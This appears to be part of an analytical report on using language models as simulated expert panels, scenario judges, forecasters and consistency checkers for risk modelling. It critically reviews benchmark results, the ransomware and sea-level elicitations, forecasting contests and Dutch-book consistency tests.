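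In a simulated panel, several instances or roles of a language model answer as if they were different experts. Such a panel costs so little that an analyst could estimate every probability in a large risk model and redo the estimates every month. Whether this is worth doing depends on how accurate the answers are, and on whether several roles played by one model add anything to what the model would answer alone.

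### The procedure

Lorenz and Fritz call their method Scalable Delphi. An analyst writes the question and gathers the evidence, and a program does the rest:

1. The program starts several copies of a model, usually five, and gives each an expert role. For cybercrime, the roles are a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
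2. Each copy receives the question and the evidence. Without seeing the other answers, it gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
3. Another copy, the mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. It does not reveal which role gave which answer or recommend a value.
4. Each role reads the summary and either revises its estimate or keeps it.
5. After the last round, the program pools the answers. It uses the mean for probabilities and the median for quantities with a lopsided spread.

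In symbols, the estimate of role *j* in round *r* is:

*qⱼ*(*r*) = *M*(*Q*, *E*, *πⱼ*, *F*(*r* − 1))

Here *M* is the model, *Q* the question, *E* the evidence, *πⱼ* the description of the role, and *F*(*r* − 1) the mediator's summary of the previous round, which is empty in the first round. Apart from random variation in the model's output, only *πⱼ* differs between the roles in the first round. In a human panel *M* would differ too, because each expert has a different education and career.

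An analyst can remove a piece of evidence, reword the question or switch to another model, then run the AI panel again to see what changes. This doesn't work reliably with human experts, because they remember their earlier answers.

### Tests against known answers

Many quantities in a risk model can never be observed, so Lorenz and Fritz test their panels on similar quantities whose true values are known. A method that fails this test should not be trusted to estimate the unobservable ones. Lorenz and Fritz also check that the estimates respond to evidence, and they count agreement with human experts only as support, because the model may share the experts' mistakes.

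The known quantities were the success rates of AI agents on three sets of computer-security tasks. They hid one result at a time and had five roles estimate it from the others. The table gives the results for the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. Errors are in percentage points.

| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the truth, GPT-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
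| Correlation with the truth, Opus 4.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Average error, GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Average error, Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Average error from guessing the mean of the other results | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Correlation within one type of task, names given | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Correlation within one type of task, names withheld | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.40 |

The models were much more accurate than the simple guess, but their correlations on BountyBench are high partly because some of its three types of task are far harder than others. Agents repaired between 25% and 90% of the software flaws but detected at most 12.5%. Someone who knew only the average for each type would reach a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the models' correlation was 0.71.

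When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations fell sharply on BountyBench and Cybench, as they had on CyberGym. The negative values arise because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so anyone who guesses near that average will tend to guess low when the true score is high.

The models relied on the names, but they had not simply memorised the scores. When asked to recall the Cybench results without seeing any other scores, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4, about three or four times their errors in the main test. Their errors were only slightly larger than usual, at 5.3 and 6.7 points, for agents whose results came out after the models' training data ended.

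On CyberGym, the highest group of estimates was the worst calibrated, where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown to the models. Scenarios for 2035 pose the same difficulty because they involve systems better than any that exist today.

The models were also worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as confidence intervals. If an analyst treated them as 90% intervals, the true value would fall outside them two to six times as often as expected.

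In these accuracy tests, the models answered once, with no mediator and no chance to revise. The tests measure the accuracy of the models' answers, but not whether the Delphi procedure improves it.

### Three human studies repeated

Lorenz and Fritz ran the full procedure on three studies that human experts had already completed. In Murray's workshop, the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5.0 points of Group A, the group that expected AI to help criminals more, while Opus 4.1's panel differed from Group A by 12.8 points and generally gave higher estimates. The models differed most from the humans on the two-hour task, where they estimated 51% to 61% and the human groups averaged 39% and 30%. The human experts noticed that the recorded solving time overstated how hard this task was, but the models may have treated it as an accurate measure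 of difficulty.

The second study came from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in which nine experts estimated ten quantities for a ransomware scenario. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The repetition isn't fully independent, because Fritz is an author of the original study and the simulated roles were adapted from it. The models' probabilities were close to the experts', but some of their counts were not. These are the median estimates after revision, assuming the most capable AI in the study:

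| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attempted attacks for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. In their final answers on these two questions, every role on both models' panels mentioned limits such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market. The models' answers differed in how tight they assumed these limits to be, and the reasons given didn't explain the difference.

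The simulated panels had a different problem with a question about ransom payments. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the amount given by victims who pay, and the human experts answered it that way. On each simulated panel, four of the five roles started instead from the average over all victims, 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000. This made it look as if the least capable AI in the study would reduce ransoms.

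The mediator then told each panel that one estimate was much higher than the rest. On GPT-5.1's panel, the role with the high estimate kept it and pointed out that the others were probably mixing two different quantities. On Opus 4.1's panel, only the role with the high estimate had read the question correctly, but it abandoned that reading and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the estimate was an outlier.

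The $165,000 never appeared in Opus 4.1's written explanations. Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the model's longer reasoning traces, so an auditor who checked only the explanations would have missed the mistake. They reworded the question and ran the panels again, and every role's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. A simulated panel can be rerun more cheaply than a human one. But the original estimates stood out partly because there were human answers to compare them with, and an analyst who uses a simulated panel to avoid hiring experts won't have those.

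The third study was a 2019 elicitation led by the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber, in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050 with strong warming, the human median was 120 millimetres and both models' medians were about 65. For 2300, GPT-5.1's figure was still about half the human one, Opus 4.1's was closer to it, and the two models' figures differed by a factor of 2.6. The models didn't reproduce the published study's results, even though their training text may have included it.

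Lorenz and Fritz also gave GPT-5.1's panel ice measurements made after the original study. The panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%, and its median for 2300 with strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The new measurements covered only a few years and showed each ice sheet within 0.2 millimetres of its earlier trend. Lowering the estimates was sensible because melting hadn't sped up, but a few years of data may not justify cutting a forecast for 2300 by a fifth. Lorenz and Fritz don't say how large the change should have been.

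Across the three studies, the models' answers matched the experts' most closely near known starting values, and least closely on distant dates and large increases in AI ability, which most questions in long-run AI scenarios are about.

### SaferAI's estimators

The ransomware study is part of a project at SaferAI, a research organisation that works on measuring AI risk. The project's use of simulated panels grew out of *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). Barrett, Fox and colleagues wanted probabilities for the separate claims in an argument that an AI system is safe. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, in 40 roles, from futurists to economists, for up to five rounds. They tested the panel on 100 Metaculus questions that had opened after the model's training data ended and had since been settled.

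The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters and was better calibrated on these questions. It also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, although this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). If the result holds up, disagreement within a simulated panel is at least a rough sign that its answer may be wrong. Barrett and colleagues' method of pooling the answers is harder to defend, because it gave more weight to roles whose estimates changed least between rounds. This favours roles that ignored good arguments as much as roles that were right from the start.

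SaferAI later replaced the 40 broad roles with five detailed profiles of cybersecurity experts, written by another language model. One is a "red team operator", who attacks companies' systems with their permission to find weaknesses. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the model first analyses a benchmark task and works out what else an AI system that can solve it could do. It then sets a plausible range, checks itself for overconfidence and underconfidence, and tests the estimate against real-world conditions. The program averages the five answers.

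Before relying on the estimators, SaferAI checked that they could infer from a task's description how long people had needed to solve it, and that they gave higher damage estimates for more capable AI. It also had them estimate AI's effect from two benchmarks, and the results were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the estimators are consistent but not that they are accurate, because an estimator that is always 20 points too low would pass the same test.

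The estimators' probabilities closely followed those of the nine human experts, but the estimators often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. They also predicted a lower total risk, and the gap widened as the AI in the question became more capable. One reason was that the estimators predicted that an AI system able to solve tidy security puzzles would probably be less useful in a real attack. Group B in Murray's workshop had made the same argument, so the estimators may have been right.

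Any errors in the models' estimates would multiply, so three quantities that were each 30% too low would leave the total at about a third of its correct value. An analyst can't fix this by assuming that models generally estimate too low. SaferAI's estimators predicted less risk than the human experts, while Opus 4.1, on the same scenario, predicted about 13 times as many attempted attacks. The direction of the difference, which may not be an error, depends on the model and the instructions.

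One human expert reviewed all the estimators' values for AI's effect in SaferAI's nine scenarios, looking for implausible ones. The estimators were more certain than the human experts, especially about very capable AI, so the published ranges may be too narrow where the experts were least sure. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right, but readers could still use the results to find the steps in an attack that deserve more study.

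### A simulated workshop

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Andrew and Alan Ross also use a model to build the scenarios. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulated five experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050, who chose the descriptors and assigned the cross-impact scores. Ten simulated stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and environmental groups, then picked one pathway, and three simulated modellers turned it into figures such as a carbon price.

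The instructions required the simulated experts to be critical and argumentative, to avoid agreeing too quickly, and to reach a single agreed answer for every item. Unlike in Scalable Delphi, one model wrote all sides of the conversation, so no expert gave a private answer before hearing the others. The disagreements in the transcript are therefore there because the instructions called for them.

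Ross and Ross published the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. A reader can look up why the panel gave any particular score, which is rarely possible with a human workshop. But Ross and Ross did not compare the scores with a human panel's, so the transcripts show how the model justified its judgements, not whether energy experts would accept them. The choice of pathway is even less informative, because the instructions favoured pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050 and the stakeholders chose one that did.

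The workshop's output is most useful as a first draft. Human experts could start from its descriptors and concentrate on the scores that determine which scenarios are consistent. They would need to score some of these before seeing the model's answers, or they might anchor on those answers.

### Early studies of AI and work

*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used a simulated panel to explore the future of AI. GPT-4o-mini played both the organiser and the experts, and the program gave each expert a random nationality, education and career. The researchers did 12 runs of five rounds each, varying the numbers of experts and questions.

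International tensions and cooperation came up in all 12 runs, and economic inequality between countries in 11. These were also always the first themes to appear. The researchers could not tell whether this came from their opening questions or from the model's own tendencies. Their main form of validation was repeating the runs, which can't settle this because a fixed tendency in the model would appear every time. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so the predictions its simulated experts made in February 2025 could not take into account the previous 15 months or so.

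In *AI-Delphi* (Nóbrega, Martinez and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo played 18 well-known figures, such as the economist Thomas Piketty and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, and answered a questionnaire on the future of work that human experts had completed in an earlier study. The simulated panel forecast that world unemployment would rise from about 12% in 2030 to 22% in 2050, and the human panel forecast a rise from 16% to 24%. The correlation between the two forecasts was 0.98.

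That number is weak evidence of agreement, because the forecasts had only the years 2030, 2040 and 2050 in common. Any two forecasts that rise steadily over three dates will correlate almost perfectly. A forecast of 1%, 2% and 3% would have done so too. The panels' rankings of possible remedies for unemployment are a better comparison, and their correlation was about 0.75. The simulated panel was also more optimistic, rating the remedies' likelihood at 3.60 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.79 from the humans.

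In a second experiment, the model simulated 15 experts on higher education in Brazil, who judged three scenarios. In the first two, universities adopt technology widely, but teaching improves in the first and gets worse in the second. All 15 simulated experts rated both of these scenarios "probable" in both rounds. It is hard to see how both could be probable for the same universities, and a real panel of 15 would be unlikely to agree so completely.

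One of the imitated experts, Nelson Maculan Filho, compared the model's answers with what he would have said and agreed with about 85% of them. Nóbrega and colleagues admit that one person is not enough to validate the method. The test also lacked a control. All 15 roles had given the same probability ratings for two of the three scenarios, so Maculan would have agreed with those ratings equally if they had come from any other role. His agreement may only show that the model gives answers that most people in his field would find reasonable. In a stronger test, he would have answered first, and the researchers would then have mixed his imitation's answers with those of other roles and checked whether his imitation's were closest to his own.

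### What the roles add

Nóbrega and colleagues argue that one model can supply a diverse panel because each role has its own background and way of reasoning. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, while the same role played by two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

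They also repeated Murray's workshop with five identical "superforecasters" in place of the five security specialists. The average estimates changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. The roles affected the wording more visibly. GPT-5.1 mentioned its assigned role or background in about 19% of its explanations and Opus 4.1 in 10%, while the human experts never mentioned theirs.

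In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) found similar uniformity when they had six models imitate six real security professionals, using details such as their jobs and industries. The models' answers varied less than the professionals' and clustered towards the middle of the scale. The size of this effect is uncertain because the study included only six professionals and used models as old as GPT-4. The researchers recommend using simulated experts to try out questionnaires and generate hypotheses, but not to replace real experts.

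Analysts can make a simulated panel disagree more by basing its role descriptions on real people's survey answers. In an experiment described in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), this raised the score for diversity before discussion from about 7.5 to 27.7, compared with a human level of about 18.8. But the discussions still didn't resemble human ones, because people mostly kept their underlying considerations and moved closer on their preferences, while the models moved closer on considerations and not on preferences. *More Is Not More* (2026) adds that diversity depends on how the roles and their interaction are designed, and that different designs produce different parts of the range of opinion, so whoever writes the instructions has a lot of control over how divided the panel looks.

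Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, either. A program could take one estimate and add random numbers to it, which would produce a varied panel with no extra knowledge. What a panel adds to a single judge depends on the correlation *r* between its members' errors. If all judges have a typical error of *e* and two of them typically differ by *d*, then for bell-shaped errors centred on zero:

*r* ≈ 1 − *d*²/(2*e*²)

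The true values in the ransomware study are unknown, but suppose the typical error was 5 percentage points, about the same as on the benchmarks. The errors of two roles on one model would then have a correlation of 1 − 2.4²/50 ≈ 0.88, and those of two different models a correlation of 1 − 4.8²/50 ≈ 0.54. By the formula for the effective number of experts, five roles on one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges, and five different models to about 1.6. Fifty roles on one model would still be equivalent to only about 1.1. If the errors were larger than 5 points, as they may well be for unobservable quantities, the correlations would be higher and the panels would be equivalent to even fewer independent judges.

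This calculation is rough, but an analyst should probably count a panel whose roles are all played by one model as a single judge. A better model would make that judge more accurate, but the panel would still count as one. Ross and Ross mention having a different model play each expert. That should help more, although different models have learned from much of the same text.

Roles may still help to uncover different readings of a question. In the ransom example, the defensive security specialist was the role that read the question correctly on both panels. The role may have caused this, but if one role on each panel had been right by luck, there would still be a one-in-five chance that it was the same role both times. The analyst can test whether roles help by asking the question five times without assigning any. If those answers differ as much as the specialists' answers do, the roles are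 adding nothing.

Whichever panel they use, analysts should keep the first-round answers. Lorenz and Fritz consider the spread of those answers and the disagreement between different models better signs of uncertainty than the final spread, because the mediator's summary moves the roles' answers closer together whether or not they are right.

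## AI models as judges and forecasters of scenarios

An analyst can also question a model directly instead of having it imitate a panel. The model can rate a finished scenario, forecast the events in it, or look for contradictions among an expert's probabilities. Each use depends on a different ability, so a model that does well at one may be unreliable at another.

### Rating finished scenarios

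*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) used GPT-4 to write short stories about harms from generative AI in the American news media of 2029. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a transparency rule, were in force. When given only a broad theme, GPT-4 wrote repetitive stories. Nine in ten of those about well-being involved mental harm, and none involved physical harm. The researchers therefore specified 50 types of harm, and GPT-4 depicted 39 of them adequately.

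They then asked 234 people to rate the stories from 1 to 5, with six people reading each pair. The original stories averaged 3.66 for severity and 3.94 for plausibility. Adding the rule lowered the average severity rating by 0.38 and hardly changed plausibility. The drop in severity depends on how GPT-4 wrote the rule into the story. In one rewritten story, a label marks a fabricated scandal as AI-generated and the public pays attention to the fact-checkers. A rater can judge how bad that outcome is, but the rating doesn't show whether real readers would notice the label.

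In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) replaced the human raters with a model because they wanted to compare far more policies than people could read about. The 31 measures they listed against political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways. They used the earlier human ratings to adjust their instructions to OpenAI's o3-mini, then tested it on 18 scenarios that 109 other people had rated. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility.

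These correlations are surprisingly high, because the people in the earlier study hardly agreed with one another. The agreement between them averaged 0.07, where 1 is perfect. Averaging explains how both results can be true. If the ratings of two people have a correlation of *r*, the averages of two separate groups of *k* people should have a correlation of:

*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.07, this is 0.31 for groups of six and 0.73 for groups of 36, about the number of people who rated each of the 18 scenarios. The model therefore predicted the crowd's average opinion roughly as well as a second crowd would have. But the raters were members of the public, and their average sense of what is plausible in 2029 is weak evidence of what will happen then.

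Plausibility matters most for checking a scenario, but it had the lowest correlation. With only 18 scenarios, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Barnett and colleagues also discarded any policy whose story the model rated below 3 for plausibility. This happened less than 0.1% of the time, so either nearly all the stories were plausible or the model could not pick out the implausible ones.

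Two of Anthropic's Claude models gave consistently lower scores than o3-mini, but the models did not differ significantly in how much their scores changed after a policy was introduced. An analyst can therefore trust a model's comparison of two versions of a scenario more than its score for either one.

A larger study had a similar difficulty with high scores. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used GPT-4o-mini to write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents do or assist with particular tasks at work. They recruited 45 workers from ten occupations, each of whom rated ten scenarios about their own job. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated all 8,356. These are some of the average ratings out of 5:

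| | Workers | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connected to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Useful | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Original | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rare | 3.00 | 1.28 |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the scenarios are well grounded, because workers found them plausible and the model's training text probably included similar ones. The averages support the first reason, but they don't show whether the workers and the model would have rejected the same scenarios. A check on scenarios has to be able to reject some, and an average of 4.81 is so high that few could have been rejected.

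The researchers also had GPT-4o rate 370 of the scenarios again. The two models rarely gave exactly the same score, but their plausibility scores fell in the same band (positive, neutral or negative) 98.9% of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because two models that each rated 99% of scenarios positively and chose the exceptions at random would still agree about 98% of the time.

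Stronger models agree better with experts on some tasks. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and the scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores. The exception was soundness, on which the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. Of the six qualities, soundness is probably the closest to a scenario's coherence.

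Agreement between several models is weaker evidence. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three models with three people as judges of legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, but each model's scores correlated with the people's average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that the majority vote of a panel of model judges was wrong on 19% to 37% of items, depending on the benchmark. They warn that models with similar training can agree for the same wrong reason.

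Ba and colleagues look for unreliable verdicts by changing the order of the answers or the scoring instructions and seeing whether the verdict changes. An analyst could do the same with two rival scenarios. The method catches some mistakes, but 6% to 24% of verdicts were still wrong among the half of the items it marked as safest.

### Forecasting the events

The best AI forecasting systems are now about level with the best human forecasters on questions about the coming months. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems and people on questions about data series such as interest rates and on questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better).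 By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

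A live contest at Metaculus avoids the problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. But a team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points, so the near tie applies to the best systems and not to any model an analyst might use.

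On market questions, some of the models' success may also come from copying market prices, which most scenarios of 2035 don't have. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites the benchmark's own finding that GPT-4.5, when given market forecasts, mostly copied them, with a correlation of 0.994 between its answers and the market's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's forecasters with the market prices for the same questions. Among forecasters with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the market price, and none beat it by more than chance would allow.

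The questions also cover short periods. All 297 questions in Metaculus's spring contest concerned events due between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but most of its questions settled so far had the shortest deadlines.

Success on such questions is weak evidence that a model can forecast 2035. In an invented example, one model puts the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack on a power grid at 2%, and another puts it at 8%.

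| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within three months | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Chance within nine years | 17% | 53% |
| Brier penalty if three months pass without an attack | 0.00003 | 0.0004 |

The two models disagree greatly about 2035, but their scores for the next three months differ by 0.0004. The gap between the best model and the superforecasters in the earlier ForecastBench round was 50 times as large. If no attack came, the evidence would take about 36 years to favour the first model by ten to one.

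Scenarios also raise conditional questions, such as how the risk would change if governments adopted strict regulation, which these contests mostly leave out. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought models had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

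Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. Governments might adopt strict regulation because a disaster had already happened, so high risk could follow regulation without resulting from it. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the effect. They can then check causal forecasts against a known answer, although a game is much simpler than AI policy.

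AI progress is unusually hard to forecast. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI then solved one. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had, so matching the superforecasters is only weak evidence that an AI model can check experts' scenarios of AI.

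### Overstated chances and sensitivity to wording

A model's probability can depend heavily on how the analyst asks for it. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models for a tilt towards good outcomes. They described 60 situations, such as exams and business projects, and asked for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. They scored each pair of percentages as:

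skew = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic. Fourteen models had a positive average skew, of up to 16.6 points. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had a negative one.

But the formula doesn't measure optimism. It adds the two answers and subtracts 100, so swapping the answers for success and failure doesn't change the result. If a plan has an even chance of success, answers of 70% for success and 30% for failure are too optimistic, yet their skew is zero. Answers of 60% to both questions have a skew of 20, though they favour neither outcome.

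The results for GPT-5.4-mini are close to this second case. It gave good outcomes an average probability of about 57% and bad ones about 56%, for a skew of 13. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that this model inflated both. The study is therefore good evidence that many models overstate the chance of whatever outcome they are asked about, and much weaker evidence that they are biased towards good outcomes. A model asked only for the chance of a catastrophe may give too high a number for the same reason. An analyst can also ask for the chance that no catastrophe happens, then divide each answer by the sum of the two so that they add up to 100%, but this wouldn't correct a consistent bias towards good or bad outcomes.

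When Cho and Koshiyama stated the true rate in the question, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared. This approach is little help with long-run AI scenarios, which have no known rate.

Changing the detail in one added sentence from unfavourable to favourable, such as giving a company's founder ten years of experience instead of none, raised GPT-5.4's estimates by 20.5 points and Sonnet's by 25.8. Some increase is reasonable because experience is relevant evidence, but a scenario's writer could raise a model's estimate considerably by choosing which details to include.

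The models also responded inconsistently to accumulating evidence. Cho and Koshiyama gave five of them evidence that grew steadily stronger in one direction, and their estimates moved the wrong way at some point in 27% to 47% of cases. Lorenz and Fritz would disqualify a model that fails to respond correctly to evidence. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so newer ones may do better. An analyst can easily repeat the test on the model they plan to use.

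Careful instructions don't reliably improve a model's forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 questions settled after the models' training data ended. Most prompts made little difference. Asking for the frequency of similar past events helped slightly, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, the standard method of updating probabilities on new evidence, worsened the average Brier score by 0.03, more than the gap between the best and worst of the four models. This instruction pushed their answers further from 50% without making them more accurate. The models are now old, but an instruction that sounds rigorous still needs testing before an analyst relies on it.

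### Testing the logic

Checking whether probabilities are consistent doesn't require the model to know anything about the future. Suppose an expert assesses a scenario for 2035 with two conditions: AI systems do nearly all the research at the leading AI companies (*A*), and a treaty limits the largest training runs (*B*). The expert answers four separate questions:

- The chance of *A* is 60%.
- If *A* happens, the chance of *B* is 50%.
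- The chance of the whole scenario, *A* and *B* together, is 40%.
- The chance that the scenario does not happen is 70%.

The answers pass the simplest test, because the whole scenario is less likely than *A* alone. But the chances that it will and won't happen add up to 110% instead of 100%. The chance of the whole scenario also conflicts with the chances of its parts:

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* if *A*) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, not 40%

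An expert who accepted bets at these odds could lose money whatever happened. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In this one, a trader makes three bets with the expert, using tickets that pay £100:

- The trader sells the expert a ticket on the whole scenario for £40.
- The trader buys half a ticket on *A* for £30.
- The trader buys a ticket on *B* for £50, which the expert refunds if *A* doesn't happen.

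| Outcome | Ticket on the scenario | Half-ticket on *A* | Ticket on *B* | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | −£60 | +£20 | +£50 | £10 |
| *A* without *B* | +£40 | +£20 | −£50 | £10 |
| No *A* | +£40 | −£30 | £0 | £10 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a similar guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is. Applying its formulas to the expert's first three numbers gives consistent replacements of 63%, 56% and 35%. On a logarithmic score, the replacements would score better than the originals by the same amount whichever of the three outcomes occurred.

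Only the expert can decide which answer to change, so they shouldn't adopt the replacements automatically. The rules of probability show that the numbers conflict, but not which one is wrong. In this case, the 70% chance that the scenario won't happen and the product of the probabilities of its parts both imply a 30% chance that it will. The expert may have overrated the complete story because a treaty made it easier to imagine, or underestimated the chance of a treaty when they considered it separately.

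Checking whether probabilities are consistent takes only arithmetic, but a language model can help prepare for the check. It can find linked probabilities on distant pages of a long report, or write a question about a scenario's negation if the experts weren't asked one. It shouldn't supply the missing probabilities, because models' own forecasts are often inconsistent too. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applied the same check to models' stock market forecasts and found that inconsistencies were common and often large.

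The test of logic requires the least trust in the model of the three checks, because the expert can check the reasoning behind a claimed contradiction. Nobody can yet verify a forecast for 2035 or a plausibility rating. If the model has wrongly treated "no company leads" as the opposite of "one company leads by a year", the expert can see the mistake.

However, the test can only detect inconsistent answers, and consistent answers can still be wrong. If one expert answered 6%, 50%, 3% and 97% to the same four questions and another answered 60%, 50%, 30% and 70%, both would pass, although the second thinks the scenario ten times as likely as the first.

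## When the AI model has learned from the experts it checks

AI experts publish many surveys, scenarios and essays on the open internet, where developers collect much of the text they use to train language models. When an analyst asks a model whether an expert's estimate of 30% is reasonable, the model may have learned what counts as reasonable from that expert, or from people who think alike. If it answers 32%, its agreement may not be independent evidence for the estimate.

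A model that doesn't remember an expert's figure may still have learned the experts' arguments and favourite comparisons, and so reach a similar figure by what looks like fresh reasoning. This is harder to detect than recall of the figure itself, because there is no single document to look for.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose an expert and a model each answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. An analyst who has heard only the expert should be 70% confident. If the model judges independently, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. When they agree, the analyst's confidence should rise to:

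0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84%

Now suppose the model repeats the expert's answer 80% of the time and judges for itself otherwise. When the expert is right, the model agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. When the expert is wrong, it still agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Agreement now raises the analyst's confidence only to:

(0.7 × 0.94)/(0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.86) ≈ 72%

| Share of answers the model repeats | How often the two agree | Confidence if they agree | Confidence if they disagree |
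|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 84% | 50% |
| 30% | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| 50% | 79% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 92% | 72% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | – |

The model is right 70% of the time in every row, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the copying. A high rate of agreement is not reassuring either, because more copying raises the rate while making each agreement less informative. Disagreement remains just as informative, since this model disagrees with the experts only when it has not copied them. An analyst who suspects copying can still use a model to find estimates worth rechecking, after asking it several times to rule out random variation.

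Asking more models of the same kind adds little. If five models each repeat the expert's judgement 80% of the time and all five agree with the expert, confidence in that judgement rises to 78%, which is less than agreement from one independent model would provide. It would be lower still if the five tended to make the same mistakes when they aren't repeating the expert.

Nobody knows what share of its answers a real model copies, and it is easy to assume that it copies none. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025) had ChatGPT score 1,872 statements in which British university departments described their support for research. Its scores correlated moderately to strongly with the official expert scores in 32 of 34 subjects. Kousha and colleagues conclude that the results tend to validate both the experts and ChatGPT, "assuming that they are independent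 of each other".

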